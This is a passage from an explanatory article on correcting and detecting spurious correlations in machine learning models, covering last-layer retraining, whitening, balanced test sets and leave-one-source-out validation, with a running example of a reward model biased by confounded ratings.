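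The method works because the earlier layers often learn the relevant features even when the last layer hardly uses them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The method has fewer relevant features to draw on when a very simple feature predicts the label perfectly. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The digit always matched the label in training, and the photograph's relevant features were hard to recover from the network afterwards.

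Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the original and new datasets while keeping their sizes fixed. Retraining the last layer helped substantially only when the new data was better balanced, and the result was close to that of training the whole network on data with the same balance. Some researchers had reported that retraining helped even when the new data was as unbalanced as the old, but Hill, LaBonte and colleagues concluded that those methods had improved the balance indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the network got wrong. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balanced data, and retraining one layer takes less computation than retraining the whole network.

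When only 2% of the ratings are randomly assigned, pooling hardly changes the false gap. If the company instead trains a new last layer on that 2% alone, the old approval rates no longer influence the layer. With 2,000 randomly assigned ratings, the gap between detailed and plain answers would be zero on average, with a standard error of about 0.02. A real last layer can have thousands of weights, so Kirichenko and colleagues used a penalty that sets many of them to zero.

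The earlier layers can still limit how well last-layer retraining works. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) studied images that join a digit to a photograph of an object, where the digit is misleading. They swapped each half for the same half of another image and measured how much the network's output changed. The photograph accounted for 70% of the total change after ordinary training and 82% after last-layer retraining. Many image networks average each feature over the whole picture just before the last layer, which mixes signals from the two halves. When they replaced this average with a weighting learned from the balanced data, the photograph's share rose to 95%.

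In medicine, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining only the last layer could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but left models susceptible to spurious correlations. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, changed the whole network. They balanced the data by repeating rare examples and trained the network to represent the disease separately from the confounder. Their best models combined the two methods and did better than balancing alone, with a similar amount of computation.

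A developer without a balanced dataset could try *whitening*, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) explains that the usual penalty on large weights favours features that vary a lot, as misleading features often do. Whitening removes this preference without requiring anyone to identify the misleading feature, and it improved robustness on standard benchmarks. Whitening can't help the company's reward model, because nothing in the ratings shows that the effect of detail is false.

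### Checks for remaining confounding

One check is to train a classifier to predict the hidden factor from the input, which would also have exposed the routing by jargon. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that the medical centre was easier to predict from the internal representations of ten tissue-image models than the type of tissue or cancer was. A developer can run this check only for a recorded factor, and a weak classifier can miss the link.

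Success doesn't prove harm either, because the model may not use the information. The same paper also examined the models' mistakes. Classifiers built on these models tended to confuse one cancer type with others from the same centre, which is much stronger evidence that the centre affected their predictions.

Testing on a balanced held-out set shows directly whether a model relies on a known link. In an experiment in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), colour was linked to object type. When the researchers strengthened this link from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same kind of link and fell by 21% on images without it. A developer who used only the first test would have concluded that the model was improving.

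Such a set is balanced only for the factors that its builders thought of. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* criticizes the usual benchmarks for assuming that researchers already know the groups and the misleading features. Small groups also make the result uncertain. If the worst group has 50 examples and the model gets 80% right, the standard error is almost six percentage points. The company does not have to name the factors if it tests on randomly assigned ratings.

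When data come from several sources, a developer can train on all but one and test on the one left out. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, did this with 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. Splitting the recordings at random, the usual method, consistently overestimated accuracy at a new source, even when the training data came from several sources. Leaving out a whole source gave estimates with almost no bias, but they varied more.

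The left-out source may not be new to a pretrained model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that the standard test does not account for pretraining, and that information about the left-out source can leak into the model.

The left-out source may also share the misleading link. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives an example with coloured digits from three sources. Colour correlated with the label in the same direction in two sources and in the opposite direction in the third. Standard methods stayed accurate when tested on either of the two similar sources but did badly on the third. If the company treated each month of ratings as a source and left one month out, its reward model would pass the test, because the same software assigned the answers in every month.
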